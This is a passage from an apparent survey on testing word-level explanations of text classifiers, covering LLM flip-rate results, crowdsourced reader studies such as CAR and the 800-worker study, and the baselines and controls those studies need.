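| LLaMA 8B | 79.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| LLaMA 70B | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% | 43.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 93.5% | 82.4% | 42.5% | 60.2% |
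| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% | 54.3% | 59.8% |

The flip rate depended most on model size. Across both tasks in the study, film reviews and logical relations between sentences, it rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Annotators had marked about 31% of the words in the film reviews, and the smallest LLaMA model's edits landed in marked passages about that often, as random edits would.

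Listing the words first made the larger models' edits look more human. Compared with the basic prompt, it lowered the flip rate for the three largest Qwen models but raised it for all four LLaMA models. Kalyvas and colleagues say the lists reduced faithfulness. That fits better with the comparison with the single conversation, since seven of the ten models did worse with lists than in that conversation.

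A flip shows only that the model can write a text that it will classify differently. The words it replaced may not have driven the first decision, because the new words add evidence of their own. A more direct test is to delete the listed words without replacing them and measure the change in the contrast score. The same prompt could also ask for the words that support the opposite label. Deleting those should make the original label more probable, and if a review has no opposing evidence, the model should list nothing.

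## Asking readers which side the highlighted words support

Human readers can also test a rationale. The tester hides every word of a review except the selected ones, shows what remains to someone who hasn't read the review, and asks for the sentiment. A factual rationale succeeds if the reader names the true label, and a counterfactual rationale succeeds if the reader names the opposite one. "Great acting but dull plot" has a positive label, so the counterfactual rationale "dull plot" succeeds if a reader who sees only those words answers "negative".

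The hidden words should leave visible gaps. If a method selected "great" and "plot", printing them side by side would make them look like praise for the plot. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, print a dot for each hidden word to prevent this.

### CAR's reader study

Chang and colleagues ran this test on CAR and POST-EXP, which select words for each class, and on RNP, which gives only one rationale per review. They set aside 100 reviews from each dataset, balanced between the two labels, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The Amazon reviews had ratings of two or four stars, because such reviews often mention both good and bad points. Workers had to pick a label even if they were unsure, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The success rates were:

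| Method | Books, factual | Electronics, factual | Books, counterfactual | Electronics, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 0.81 | 0.79 | not applicable | not applicable |
| POST-EXP | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| CAR | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

CAR did best in every column. With one answer per review, guessing would usually give a rate between 0.40 and 0.60. CAR's counterfactual rates are above that range and POST-EXP's are within it, but the gaps between the two methods (0.09 and 0.06) are small for 100 reviews.

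Lucky guesses make the gap between the two sides look smaller than it is. If some readers recognised the intended side and the rest guessed, a rate of 0.68 would mean that only 36% recognised it, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. By the same calculation, 82% would have recognised the factual side for books.

However, 50% may be too high a baseline for counterfactual rationales. Random words from a favourable review probably contain more praise than criticism, so readers who saw them should answer "negative" less than half the time. POST-EXP's 0.59 may therefore be further above chance than it appears, but Chang and colleagues didn't test random words.

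For beer and hotel reviews, readers also had to say which of three aspects the words described, which lowers the success rate of guessing to 16.7%. CAR's counterfactual rationales gave these results:

| Aspect | Opposite sentiment named | Aspect named | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Beer, aroma | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Beer, palate | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Hotel, location | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
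| Hotel, service | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its bar chart shows higher joint rates for beer, apparently because it plots the aspect column by mistake.

On hotel cleanliness, both CAR (0.08) and POST-EXP (0.06) did worse than guessing. Chang and colleagues suggest that comments on cleanliness are often very short and clearly positive or negative, so they contain no opposing evidence. CAR often selected words about other aspects instead. Those words led readers to the opposite sentiment 62% of the time (69% in the paper's text), but only 13% of answers named cleanliness as the topic.

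Cleanliness would have been CAR's best hotel result if the study had asked readers only about sentiment. When reviews have a single overall label, there is no aspect question to reveal such a failure. For example, a method could select "brutal murder" from the plot summary in a favourable review of a thriller, and readers might well answer "negative".

### Readers and wrong predictions

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) gave readers three tasks and called an explanation supporting the predicted class "evidence" and one opposing it "counter-evidence". When a two-class model mislabels a review, the predicted class is the counterfactual one, so the evidence for it is a counterfactual rationale.

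Their second task is close to CAR's test. Readers saw only the three top words or phrases for the predicted class and guessed the class. The texts were Amazon reviews and scientific abstracts that a convolutional network had classified with over 90% confidence. Half of the 100 texts in each set were misclassified. A correct answer scored 1 if the reader was confident and 0.5 if not, a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5, and "no preference" scored 0. On the Amazon reviews, where three workers answered each question, the averages included:

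| Method | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees, phrases | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM adapted to text, phrases | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, phrases | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The decision trees imitate the network's final layers, and DeepLIFT passes the difference between the text's score and a blank text's score back through the network. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation conveyed the predicted label fairly well when it was correct, but no better than random phrases when it was wrong. A study limited to correctly classified reviews would have missed this. The top three methods worked about equally well whether the label was correct or wrong, but the network was very confident in these wrong labels, so the reviews may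 have contained unusually strong evidence for them.

In the first task, readers compared highlights from a well-trained network and a poorly trained one and chose the more reasonable model. On the Amazon reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights.

In the third task, readers saw the top evidence and counter-evidence for predictions with less than 70% confidence, together with the predicted class and its probability, and guessed the true class. On the Amazon reviews, readers' scores averaged 0.10 with the best method, not significantly better than the 0.05 with random words. Even with random words, readers scored 0.53 when the network was right and −0.43 when it was wrong, so they were probably following the displayed prediction. A test of the selected words should therefore hide the prediction.

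LIME scored only 0.02 on this task. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that it found good evidence for both classes, which left readers undecided. A method can therefore find good evidence for each class without helping readers choose between them, which is a reason to test the two sides separately.

### The study with 800 workers

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on a BERT classifier, using film reviews and news articles. Half of the 800 workers judged correctly classified texts and half judged misclassified ones. Five workers judged each selection of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words and could answer "I don't know". A selection succeeded if the true label got more votes than any other answer. For correctly classified film reviews, the overall scores, which give more weight to the harder, shorter selections, were:

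| Method | Score, % |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 |
| Gradient | 79.5 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 66.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 |
| Gradient × input | 52.1 |
| Random words | 42.9 |
| LIME | 39.0 |

Integrated gradients also came first on news articles. Only the top four methods in the table did significantly better than random words on both datasets. Random words scored below 50% partly because "I don't know" counted as a failure when it won the vote.

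Attention weights came close to integrated gradients, although they have no sign and don't depend on the class. This was possible because the study tested only whether readers could name the true label.

LIME did best on Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's second task but worse than random words in Lu and colleagues' study. The two studies used different networks, and LIME's settings may also have mattered, since a reader study tests a method's settings as well as its formula. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had LIME learn from 5,000 altered copies of each text, while Lu and colleagues kept a software library's default settings.

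For the texts the model misclassified, Lu and colleagues again counted how often readers named the true label. On film reviews, this rate fell sharply for the methods that had done well. Lu and colleagues didn't report how often readers named the model's wrong label, so these results don't show whether the highlighted words supported that label.

### What a convinced reader shows

A method can change what a phrase means by hiding part of it. If it selects "good" from "not good", the reader answers "positive" and the test records a success, although the reviewer was criticising something. Chang and colleagues warned their workers about this, using the example of "This is not bad" with "not" hidden. The warning may also have made some of them doubt selections that preserved the original meaning.

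This also happens in practice. One of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's examples is a review of a kitchen tool whose handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". LIME ranked "comfortably" among its top three words for the positive label, and the text version of Grad-CAM highlighted "comfortably in my hand". The review's label is positive, so either result could help a factual rationale succeed, even though the sentence is a complaint.

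A reader's answer also can't show that the classifier used the selected words. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the invented review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." It describes a hypothetical model that labels the review negative because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed", as a person would. Most readers would accept that highlight, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the label.

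They propose classifying the full text with the model, selecting words, and then checking that the model gives those words alone the same label. For a counterfactual rationale, the tester would check for the opposite label. This catches words that persuade people but not the classifier, though it doesn't catch words whose meaning changes when the surrounding context is cut. For the classifier that reads "not bad" as mildly positive, "bad" alone would still pass as negative evidence, so the tester also needs to run the deletion test.

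Reader studies are better at catching hidden codes. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a network to predict other models' decisions using only the positions of their highlighted words. For one type of model, it was right on 69% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 50% by chance. People are unlikely to work out such a code, so a selection of commas that signals "negative" to a model would fail a test with readers.

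Accurate highlights can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot study in which workers judged 50 beer reviews with advice from a linear classifier, with 50 workers in each condition. The highlights came from the classifier's weights. Highlighting the words for the predicted class made workers rely more on the advice even when it was wrong. The effect was weaker when the highlights showed both classes, but neither version significantly changed overall accuracy.

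### Controls for a reader study

Highlighting random words as a baseline shows how much readers can infer from any part of the review. A useful second baseline highlights the most negative words according to a sentiment dictionary, without using the classifier. If readers find those words as convincing as the ones the attribution method selects, the study hasn't shown that the method reveals anything about the classifier.

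Selections made by people give a realistic upper target, because a success rate that can look low on its own may match what people achieve. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, had people answer multiple-choice questions from English exams after reading one sentence that supported a particular answer. They chose a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time without any sentence, 31.1% with a sentence selected by a trained model, and 30.4% with one selected by people.

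Showing whole phrases makes it harder to hide a "not", but a short phrase such as "comfortably in my hand" can still leave it out. A full clause or sentence is safer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) supports this with a finding from question answering, where showing influential sentences helped a language model predict another model's answers more than showing single words did.

The random baseline must use phrases too. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's second task, switching from words to phrases raised relevance propagation's score on scientific abstracts from 0.26 to 0.44. But the score for random selections also rose, from 0.07 to 0.29, so the improvement may have come simply from showing more text.

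As in the comparison with annotations, all methods should show the same amount of text. Longer selections can be less clear than shorter ones. Using integrated gradients, Lu and colleagues found 28 correctly classified film reviews out of 100 whose label readers recognised from a short selection but not from some longer one. In one negative review, readers recognised the label from 5 and 10 words but not from 20 or more, probably because the added words included "well". Testing several lengths would reveal such reversals. Each reader should see a review only once, as in that study, so that they can't use an earlier selection to work out the label.

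Readers should also be able to answer "no evidence", and the tester should report those answers separately from wrong ones. Suppose 100 readers see neutral words from a wholly favourable review. If they must choose between "positive" and "negative", about 50 may answer "negative" and seem to confirm a counterfactual rationale. With a "no evidence" option, most could say that the words support neither side.

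The tester can check whether the study is sensitive enough by deliberately making some explanations worse. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did this with charts of data over time, giving different groups highlights that overlapped the correct region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. For text, the tester could highlight random words in place of a growing share of the selected ones and see when readers' success starts to fall.

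Language models can replace human readers at much lower cost, but they may ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed language models explanations of some examples, then asked them to predict a classifier's labels for other, complete texts. On IMDB, the models gave the true label nearly every time, whatever explanation they had seen, although the classifier had mislabelled half of the test reviews. Hiding the unselected words mostly prevents the models from judging the full review themselves. Poché and colleagues also recommend using several language models and including many of the classifier's errors. Before relying on a language model, the tester could compare its answers with people's on a sample that includes selections with a negation cut out and reviews with no opposing evidence.
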